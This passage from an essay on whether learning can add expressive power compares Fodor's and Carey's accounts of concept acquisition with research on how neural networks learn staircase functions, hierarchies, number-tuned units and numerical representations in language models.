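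Fixed features are enough for some functions, and Yehudai and Shamir also proved that networks whose features barely change can learn low-degree polynomials. Their negative result shows that reweighting a fixed stock of features cannot account for what ordinary networks learn. It does not apply to Fodor's learner, who can build new formulas as well as weigh old ones.

### Staircases

Two functions that are equally easy to write down, and equally hard for a method with fixed features, can differ greatly in how hard they are for a network to learn. Suppose a network has d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1, and has to learn one of these functions:

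x1x2x3

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

Both functions depend on only three of the inputs, and the network has to learn which three. The product x1x2x3 is −1 if an odd number of the three inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise. This function, called parity, extends XOR to three inputs.

With the lone product, giving weight to x1 does not help, because the answer is +1 half the time whatever x1 is. The same is true of any two of the three inputs. The error falls only when the network responds to all three together, so at the start the gradient contains very little information about which inputs matter. In the other function, the network can reduce the error by learning the term x1 alone. Once it has a feature that follows x1, it can more easily learn x1x2, and then x1x2x3. Researchers call this a staircase function because each term adds one input to the term before it.

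Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples for either function. A network with one trained hidden layer can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to d, but this is not enough for the lone product. The same researchers estimated how many are enough in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of examples for d = 100 are:

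| | x1x2x3 | x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | d³ = 1,000,000 | d³ = 1,000,000 |
| Trained features | d² = 10,000 | d = 100 |

These estimates depend on what Abbe and colleagues call the leap of a function. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are in the order that keeps this number smallest. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the lone product a leap of 3. A function with leap k takes about d^(k−1) training steps, or d steps if k is 1, with a fresh example at each step. The product of six inputs therefore takes about d⁵ steps. If the function also contains the product of the first three, the leap falls from 6 to 3 and the number of steps to about d². With d = 100 inputs, the number of steps falls from about ten billion to ten thousand.

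The general formula is a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for certain functions of normally distributed inputs and for networks with one hidden layer, using a modified form of training. They expect that reusing examples would lower the number required, to about d^1.5 for the product of three inputs.

The idea first appeared in *The staircase property*, by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), which also reports an experiment with a more ordinary network with 30 inputs and five layers. When the network was trained on a staircase with ten steps, from x1 up to the product x1x2…x10, its error fell almost to zero, and it learned the terms in order of length. When trained on the product of ten inputs alone, the same network did no better than guessing.

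These results support only a limited version of the claim that a network needs simpler features before it can learn more complex ones. A network can compute the product of ten inputs without the shorter products, but training has almost no chance of finding the right weights in a reasonable time. The function itself must also contain the simpler steps, because the network learns x1 first only if x1 by itself helps to predict the answer. In a photograph, edges and lines probably do help a little to tell one kind of object from another, so training would favor detecting them even before the network can combine them into anything else.

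The gap between what an architecture can compute and what it can learn is especially wide for parity. A tree-shaped network with n − 1 nodes can compute the parity of n inputs if each node takes the XOR of two values. But *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that gradient descent cannot learn the class of parity functions in a number of steps polynomial in n. In the tree networks it studies, there is still a path from a half-learned state to lower error, but the start of the path is extremely flat. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that people can construct transformers that compute parity, but transformers have difficulty learning it.

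### A hierarchy with synonyms

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task that is still artificial but structured more like images and language. In its random hierarchy model, a class such as "portrait" corresponds to several equivalent groups of high-level features. Each high-level feature corresponds in turn to several equivalent groups of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. The researchers choose these rules at random. The network receives only the lowest-level features and the class label, so it must learn which groups are equivalent.

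Suppose there are eight classes, eight features at each level, and eight synonyms for every class and feature. Each synonym is a pair of lower-level features, and there are three levels of rules. An input is then a string of 2³ = 8 features, and there are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, the number of examples a deep network needs is roughly

number of classes × (number of synonyms)^(number of levels)

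which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Networks with one hidden layer, which the researchers tested on a version with two levels, learned the task only after training on a large share of all possible inputs.

Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy. This result separates what the architecture can represent from what the network can learn more clearly than the staircases do, because the architecture was suitable in every case and the networks failed only when their features did not change.

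In the successful networks, the second layer learned a feature that ignores which synonym is present, and this took about as much training data as the network needed to begin classifying correctly. As the amount of data increased, the networks learned to ignore synonyms at all levels of the hierarchy together, rather than learning the simple features with a little data and the complex ones only with more.

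Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that a deep convolutional network, trained one layer at a time, can learn such tasks from about as many examples as the formula predicts. It remains a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more. The proof requires the label to be correlated with the lower-level features, as it is in the staircase functions, so that the early layers can learn something before the later ones do. It also requires the designer to know how many features make up each group.

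The layers in this proof learn stand-ins that are good enough for the next layer to use, not the original rules, which generally cannot be recovered from inputs and labels alone. So even when a researcher has built a definite hierarchy into the data, a network can succeed without intermediate features that match it exactly.

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, combined a result about learning with one about the range of an architecture. They studied functions in which each level multiplies together products from the level below. With eight inputs, the simplest version is a weighted sum of three parts:

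x1x2 + x3x4 + x5x6 + x7x8

x1x2x3x4 + x5x6x7x8

x1x2x3x4x5x6x7x8

A deep network can learn the pairs in its first layer, combine them into fours in the next, and then combine those into the product of all eight. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Ren and colleagues proved that such networks can learn these functions efficiently, though with a training method that differs from ordinary gradient descent. They also proved that networks whose depth stays constant as the number of inputs grows cannot approximate these functions unless they have an enormous number of units or very large weights. This second result covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU, but not ReLU.

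If these conditions turn out not to matter much, depth affects both how large a network must be to represent a function and whether the network can learn that function through features that are each easy to learn.

### Minds with no expressive power left to gain

Rule and Piantadosi approach Fodor's argument through the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. Some Turing machines can simulate all the others, and any system that can do this is called Turing-universal. If Turing machines can carry out every possible computation, as is usually assumed, nothing could add to the expressive power of a Turing-universal system.

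The primitives of a universal system can be very simple. In Rule 110, a row of black and white squares changes step by step. Eight rules determine each square's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, since people can learn programming languages and reason about how universal machines behave. If concepts are computations, a person with unlimited time and memory could already express every concept. Fodor would then be right that learning adds no expressive power, but only for this reason.

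On this view, Fodor was wrong to suppose that people become able to think about foxes by acquiring the primitive FOX. The argument probably depends on a theory of what gives concepts their content, though Rule and Piantadosi present it as independent of any particular one. On the theories that Fodor, Laurence and Margolis, and Shea defend, a concept's content depends partly on its connections with things in the world. A universal machine could run whatever program runs in the mind of someone thinking about foxes, but if nothing had ever connected its symbols with foxes, those theories give no reason to say that it was thinking about them. Turing universality guarantees that a mind can perform the computation, which is enough for having the concept only if computation alone fixes content.

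Rule and Piantadosi's other argument does not need that assumption. They argue that real minds, which have limited memory and time, can gain expressive power by chunking, or naming a combination of symbols and then treating it as a single symbol. A person who can combine at most five symbols at once cannot directly express a concept that requires six primitives. But if she first names two chunks of three primitives each, she can express the concept by combining those two names. If every chunk combined five symbols, her longest concepts would grow from five primitives to 25 after one round of chunking and to 125 after two.

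Chunking works for the same reason that h made XOR available to a readout. Like the stored combinations in Zhao, Lucas and Bramley's model, chunks don't change the compositional closure, but they let a limited learner reach more of it. Fodor accepted nearly the same point about the benefits of learning a natural language, but his argument concerned idealised minds without limits on memory or time. Rule and Piantadosi consider this a mistake, because no person has such a mind. That is a good reason to study bounded learners, but it does not refute Fodor's 1975 claim, which was explicitly about unbounded ones.

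### Possession by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi also reject the assumption that a mind either possesses a concept or doesn't. They propose a measure:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

Here T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the information the learner has to get from the environment to select c.

They illustrate this with word processors that can produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate contains 587,000 bits of information. A program with only an ordinary keyboard hardly possesses the book, because the user has to supply practically all of that information. A program that also has a button for printing the whole text possesses nearly all of it. With 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the user supplies only the order of the chapters, which takes 57 bits.

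A program with a button for each of the book's 4,850 sentences possesses about 91 per cent of the text, since the order of the sentences takes about 52,400 bits to specify. Rule and Piantadosi give this quantity, R, as 36,316 bits, which would raise the share to 94 per cent, but their figure is a natural logarithm. Every version of the program has a keyboard, so all of them can produce exactly the same texts, and they differ only in how much the user has to add.

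A trained feature is like one of these buttons. Before training, an engineer who wanted a circle detector to take its input from curves would have to specify a whole circuit of weights, starting from edges. After training, she only has to specify which existing feature to use, which takes nine bits in a layer with 512 features. The rest of the information is already in the network. Some of it came from the designers, who made the network apply the same weights everywhere in the image, and much of the rest came from the photographs. By this measure, the network possesses curves to a greater degree after training, even though its architecture could have computed them before.

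The staircase functions show a weakness in the measure. Suppose a learner knows the form of the function but not which of 100 inputs it depends on. There are 161,700 ways to choose three inputs for the lone product, so specifying them takes about 17 bits. For the staircase, the order also matters, so there are 970,200 possibilities, which takes about 20 bits. The staircase requires slightly more information, yet a network learns it in far fewer steps.

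Rule and Piantadosi allow R to exceed T. They suggest that people may find relativity harder to learn than its content alone would predict, because they already think of space and time in Newton's way. The roughly 10,000 examples that the network goes through to learn the lone product should not all count toward R, though, because R is meant to exclude information that a learner encounters but does not extract, and the network needs to extract only 17 bits. The product is difficult because of the amount of training it takes to find those bits, which has to be measured separately.

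### Networks of fixed size

A network such as InceptionV1 is not Turing-universal. It passes every image through the same number of layers and has no tape for storing intermediate results, but some computations need more steps or memory than any fixed limit allows. (A language model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning and reading it back, but its memory is still limited.) A larger network could compute functions that InceptionV1 cannot, so the argument that a universal mind has no expressive power left to gain does not apply to networks of this kind.

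The chunking argument applies much better to networks. A fixed number of layers limits how many times a network can combine its inputs, and each later layer can treat a feature from an earlier one as a single symbol. Without curve detectors, InceptionV1's later layers would have to build spirals from lines in the few steps that remain.

A person can use the name of one chunk in forming the next, and can repeat this for as long as her memory allows. In InceptionV1, however, a feature is available only to the layers after the one in which it forms, and the number of layers is fixed. The features also compete for a limited number of units. A network that has used up its layers can still improve by replacing some features with more useful ones, but to build further on all its features, it would need more layers, which its designers would have to add.

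## Whether any network learns by bootstrapping in Carey's sense

A network can come to represent more than it did before without going through anything like the process Carey describes in children. Her theory concerns the route to a new concept as well as the result, and her account of counting implies five conditions on that route:

1. The learner first holds a set of symbols as placeholders, whose meaning comes only from their relations to one another.
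2. The learner also has other representations, acquired separately and already in use.
3. The learner aligns the two by analogy or induction.
4. The outcome expresses something that none of the earlier systems could express.
5. The new symbols have a role in thought that the process itself created, with no slot waiting for them.

Some of Carey's own examples fit this list loosely. The astronomer Johannes Kepler began with the hypothesis that something in the sun causes the planets to move, and from this he developed the idea of a force. He understood the hypothesis, so his placeholder was hardly an empty symbol. A case can therefore fall short on one condition and still resemble bootstrapping, unless that condition is alignment, because without alignment nothing distinguishes bootstrapping from other ways of learning.

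### The curve detector

InceptionV1's curve detectors had no placeholder stage. Random weights connected the future curve units to later layers from the start, but random connections lack the stable structure of a memorised list. There was no alignment either, because gradient descent involved no comparison between structures. Even the second condition is doubtful, since training shaped the edge detectors and the curve units at the same time.

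InceptionV1's curve detectors don't fit Carey's easy route, by which a bunting learns north and a person forms the concept KANGAROO. The bunting has a slot for north before it sees the sky, but InceptionV1's design reserved no units for curves. With different starting weights, the same units could have become fur detectors. Their role developed as later layers came to use them for circles and spirals. The network's output units are a better match for the bunting, because the designers assigned one to each label before training and the photographs then determined what would activate it.

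So the curve detector fits neither route. Like the easy route, it needs no placeholders or analogy, but like bootstrapping, it involves a role that nobody prepared. Carey allows that other processes may create new concepts, and training a network could be one of them, if it produces concepts at all.

### Perceptual and conceptual representations

Carey says that the bunting's representation of north is closer to perception than to thought, and she says the same of most products of specialised animal learning. Conceptual representations, in her account, take part in reasoning. Perceptual mechanisms produce approximate magnitudes, for example, but she calls these magnitudes conceptual because they enter into comparison, addition and other arithmetic, and apply to objects, events and sounds alike. A curve detector is perceptual by her test, because it applies only to images and the units that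 use its output serve only to name objects.

In *First Thoughts*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf also argues that concepts differ from percepts in their functional role rather than their content, so a child's earliest concepts might have a perceptual format. On this view, a representation of curves could be a concept, but the curve detector isn't one because the network can do so little with it.

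Carey has since given more weight to the format of representations. A picture-like representation mirrors what it represents, while a sentence-like one has separate symbols for NOT, ALL and SAME. Infants who hear strings such as "pi pi pi" notice that "du du mo" breaks the pattern, but they don't notice such a break when the strings have five or six syllables. They seem to store the pattern itself, up to the limit of their memory, without thinking that all the syllables are the same. By this newer criterion, even infants' number systems may be perceptual. Martínez Manrique (2024) argues that infants' basic representations may be independent of any one sense despite their supposedly picture-like format, and questions whether they are as unrelated to later, language-based concepts as the discontinuity thesis implies.

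A more demanding test is whether a representation combines freely with others. Someone who can think that the dog is asleep and that the cat is hungry can also think that the dog is hungry. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf (2008) holds that having a concept includes being able to use its mental symbol in indefinitely many thoughts. For example, a child who has just encountered a kangaroo for the first time can immediately wonder whether any live on the moon.

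A curve detector combines only with the features that later weights connect it to. InceptionV1 cannot represent "a curve that is not part of a wheel" unless training has built something that computes it. Features in language models combine more flexibly, as the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. A concept need not combine with everything, but KANGAROO combines far more freely than a representation limited to fixed connections.

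### Number-tuned units in vision networks

Number is Carey's main example, so networks that respond to number allow a closer comparison. An early model by Dehaene and Changeux had number perception wired in. *The Challenge of Modeling the Acquisition of Mathematical Concepts* (2020) describes how later models learned it instead.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to name the objects in about 1.2 million photographs, a task unrelated to number. They then showed it 336 images of between 1 and 30 dots or other shapes. Some of the images kept the total area and density of the dots constant across numbers, so that units responding to area would not be mistaken for number detectors. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) responded to number, and their responses did not differ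 significantly between types of image. Each responded most strongly to one number and less to numbers further from it.

Nasr and colleagues fed these units' activations into a small second network, which learned to judge whether two images showed the same number of dots. It was right on 81 per cent of new pairs, where guessing would give 50. Like people and monkeys, it made more mistakes when the numbers were close together or large.

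Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, rejected the finding on statistical grounds. To pass the test, a unit had to show a significant effect of number and no significant effect of image type. With only seven images for each combination of number and type, the test could miss a unit's sensitivity to the size or shape of the dots. When Zhang and Wu used 20 images per combination, about 2 per cent of the units passed, and with 80 images none did. They also ran the original test on a network with random weights, where 12.8 per cent of the units passed, more than in the trained network.

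The stricter test could be unfair, because with enough images even a trivial effect of dot size will disqualify a unit that responds mostly to number. But Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, and about 60 per cent of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. The test can evidently detect number units produced by training, so the criticism is hard to dismiss.

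Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, instead took the number-tuned units in untrained networks to be real, and to show how a sense of number could arise without learning, according to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021). In a related paper, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues made an untrained network by shuffling the weights in each convolutional layer of AlexNet, the older vision network.

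The KAIST group traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose activity steadily rises or falls with number. Random connections could combine these into a unit that responds most to four dots. For example, suppose one unit outputs ReLU(4 − n) for n dots and another outputs ReLU(n − 4). A third unit starts from 2, subtracts both outputs and applies ReLU. It gives 2 for four dots, 1 for three or five, and 0 for every other number. Among thousands of random combinations, some will have roughly this form. However, Nasr and colleagues found very few rising and falling units in their trained network. Removing them from the last three layers lowered its score on the matching task only from 81 to 77 per cent.

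Training on photographs may help a network judge number when other quantities in the images conflict with it. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), both trained and untrained versions of AlexNet had number-tuned units, and a simple classifier could use either version to tell which of two images had more dots. But when number conflicted with other quantities, the untrained version was right 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and the trained version 60.6 per cent. The KAIST group had reported success in an untrained network even when dot size or total area pointed to the wrong answer, so the result may depend on how the test sets up the conflict. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) also found that trained and untrained networks represent number differently in realistic scenes, and suggests that training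 helps by teaching the network to separate objects from their background.

AlexNet dates from 2012, so its 60.6 per cent is weak evidence of how well the vision models of 2026 can count. For the comparison with children, the kind of representation matters more than the score. Units that respond most to eight dots and somewhat less to seven or nine resemble the approximate magnitudes that infants have before they learn any number words. These units could serve as the existing representations that bootstrapping draws on, but nothing in these networks acts as a count list.

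### Learning numerals and learning to count

The network that Zhang and Wu trained on number had something like numerals, because it had to choose among 16 labels. It was right on 95.6 per cent of new images like those it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent when the sizes of the objects varied 50 per cent more. It stayed accurate up to four and got worse for larger numbers, much as children do before they can count. However, children also have a separate system for tracking up to about four objects, and the network was not built with one. The network was small and was trained on 9,600 images in 2020, so its failure does not show that larger models today would also fail.

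Its labels were also unrelated to one another. The network could have learned the same task with 16 animal names as labels, and nothing it learned about the label for 8 depended on that label coming after the one for 6. An untrained network similarly treats written digits only as shapes. In *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022) found that a two-layer network with random weights could tell digits apart, but its responses didn't show the effects of size and distance typical of quantities.

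*Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023) describes a network that learned to map between numerals and quantities, which resembles the alignment in Carey's account. Training on object recognition had already given the network number-tuned units, but learning the mapping completely reorganised its number code, and the original units were not critical to the final one. In this respect the network seems to differ from Carey's child, who keeps her models of one, two and three things and uses them to work out how the list goes on.

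Other researchers compare the stages that networks and children pass through. The robot model in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) learned to count, and its progress over training resembled children's. Its network carries information from one step to the next. In one version, 28.1 per cent of the units became more active as the number grew and 27.3 per cent became less active. While the model counted, its activity followed an orderly, rotating path, which might be how it kept track of the count.

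Going through the same stages as children is weak evidence that a network learns the way they do. *Rethinking Innateness*, a book on neural networks and development, warns that a gradual mechanism can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. For example, psychologists had explained a sudden change in children's use of the English past tense as a switch from rote memory to a rule, but a network with a single learning mechanism went through the same kind of change. Piantadosi's counting program likewise reproduces the stages children go through on the Give-N task without bootstrapping.

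*Understanding the Countably Infinite* (2023) tested networks on the successor function. One network used a count list and learned only a continuous, approximate notion of number. A second used place value and got 24 per cent of the test items right. Its representations also reflected the boundaries between tens, which matter for getting from 29 to 30. Neither model learned the function for the highest test range, 81 to 99, even after another 1,000 rounds of training on the full set.

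These were small networks built for one task, and the large language models of 2026 have no trouble saying what comes after 89, so the two networks' scores are less informative than the comparison between them. The first network had an ordered list but did not learn an exact rule from it. Information about how larger numbers are made up of tens and ones helped the second. Children have a similar difficulty when they extend the "one more" rule to larger numbers.

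### Numbers inside language models

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models represent the numbers they add as points on a kind of helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, while other parts are circular and repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The models appear to add by rotating around these circles, like the hands of a clock. On a circle with ten positions, for example, moving five steps on from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 12. That circle alone would give the number system of Jan, the imaginary twin whose count starts again after nine, but the other parts of the representation distinguish 2 from 12.

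A model with such a code can do more with numerals than recite them. The repeats at 10 and 100 suggest that the code is shaped largely by the way people write numbers, which the models learned from text. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied finished models, so their result does not show whether the models first developed an approximate sense of quantity and later fitted the numerals to it.

Also in 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths to count the characters in a line. It represents the running total as a position along a curved path in its activations and compares that position with the line width to determine whether the next word will fit. It learned to count characters even though training rewarded it only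 for predicting the next token.

This count looks perceptual by Carey's standard, however abstract it is. Like the bunting's representation of north, it serves a particular task. The case for calling it a concept would be stronger if the model could use the same representation to give a line's length or compare two lines.

### Bootstrapping without words

Carey's placeholders are usually words or written symbols. But in *Language and mechanisms of concept learning* (2011), a commentary on Carey's book, Weiskopf argues that Quinian bootstrapping does not depend on language or any other public symbols. He says that language, perception and causal reasoning can all provide evidence that there is a category worth having a concept for. If he is right, vision networks are not ruled out just because they don't use public symbols.

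Weiskopf had described a mechanism for this in *The origins of concepts*. The learner first judges that a certain type of thing exists, then creates a new mental symbol for it, which he calls coining. For example, a teacher might call several objects "fragile" although they look nothing alike. At first, the child can think of the property only as "whatever the teacher is calling 'fragile'". She then coins a symbol that stands for the property directly. The description fixes what the symbol refers to but is not the symbol's meaning, and she may later forget the description. If the new thing is an animal in front of her, she can pick it out as "that kind of creature" without needing a word for it.

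Weiskopf argues that this gives the learner thoughts she could not have had before, because thinking about "whatever the teacher is talking about" is different from thinking about fragility. Fodor could answer that the description already let her think about the right property. But if the teacher had been talking about something else, the description would have picked out a different property, while the coined symbol would still refer to fragility.

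Carey once suspected that only humans can bootstrap, since the process relies on external symbols. The experiments with Alex the parrot and the macaques changed her mind. They show that a learner can align two ordered structures without human grammar. They support Weiskopf only in part, because the animals used symbols that people had taught them, so the experiments don't show that a learner can do this without public symbols.

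If Weiskopf is right, InceptionV1's lack of words does not disqualify it. Two networks, one trained on pictures and the other on sounds, could in principle bootstrap by finding a shared structure. But InceptionV1 does not bootstrap, because it never holds one structure and matches it to another.

### Words as placeholders in text-trained models

A model trained only on text is a better candidate. It has learned words through their relations to other words, such as that "scarlet" is close to "crimson", or that "seven" comes after "six" and there are seven days in a week. This resembles a very large placeholder structure. If the model later learns to connect the words with images or with a robot's movements, the first three of Carey's conditions might hold.

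Whether the words are placeholders depends on what gives them meaning. Some philosophers hold that a symbol can get its meaning entirely from its conceptual role, which is its relations to other symbols and its use in inference. Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this view to large language models in 2022 and argued that the models probably capture important aspects of meaning without a direct link to the world. On that view, "seven" may mean seven even in a model that has never received an image, and learning to recognise seven dots would give the model a new use for a concept it already had.

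One difficulty for this view is that the same relations can fit different things. Ten symbols in a fixed order could stand for numbers, floors of a building or places in a queue. Ordinary text contains so many other relations that a complete mix-up is unlikely, but relations alone do not guarantee that the symbols refer to anything. Carey also requires connections with the world, so on her account the words of a text-only model would have only part of their meaning. The model may still have some of those connections through the people who wrote the text, since they had seen what they described.

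An example with invented numbers shows how alignment could work. Suppose a model has learned from text to place five colour words around a circle, with "red" at 0°, "orange" at 72°, "yellow" at 144°, "green" at 216° and "blue" at 288°. A vision network has its own circle of hues, but nobody knows how the two circles line up. The experimenter pairs "red" with the hue at 40°, but the circles could still run in the same direction or in opposite ones. A second pair, "orange" with 112°, shows that they run in the same direction. The hue for "green" must then be at 256°, although no one has shown the model anything green.

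Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried something similar in 2022. They gave language models a few examples of what a word such as "left" meant in a small grid world, then tested them on related words such as "right". The smaller models had difficulty, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, extended the mapping to several words for which it had seen no examples. One would expect this if the model relied partly on the relations among the words. The grid was described in text, however, so the experiment did not connect the words with images.

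Even a perfect result with colours would leave the fourth condition in doubt. In the example, the vision network could already represent the hue at 256°, and the text model already had the word. Learning to match the word to the hue is only what Fodor called belief fixation. Alignment increases expressive power only if the combined system can represent something that neither part could represent alone.

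Number is therefore a better test than colour. An experimenter could start with a vision network that represents small sets exactly and larger ones only roughly, and a text model that knows the order of the number words. She would pair "one" to "four" with sets of dots, then present seven dots, one at a time, and ask for the right word. If the model had only extended its rough sense of quantity, its answers should vary more as the numbers grow. If it had matched each new dot with the next word, it should reliably answer "seven".

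Success would not show where the exactness came from. A defender of conceptual role could say that the text model had the concept of exactly seven all along, and a Fodorian could say that the two systems together contained the materials for it. But the experiment could establish whether alignment took place if the experimenter also trained a second text model on the same text with "seven" and "eight" swapped throughout, then gave it the same four pairs. If the second model got its larger numbers by following the list, it should call seven dots "eight".

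Current models that handle both text and images do not provide this evidence. Their training typically includes many images paired with descriptions, so a model that correctly outputs "seven" may have learned the word from pictures of seven things. The test requires a model trained without any such pictures paired with the word.
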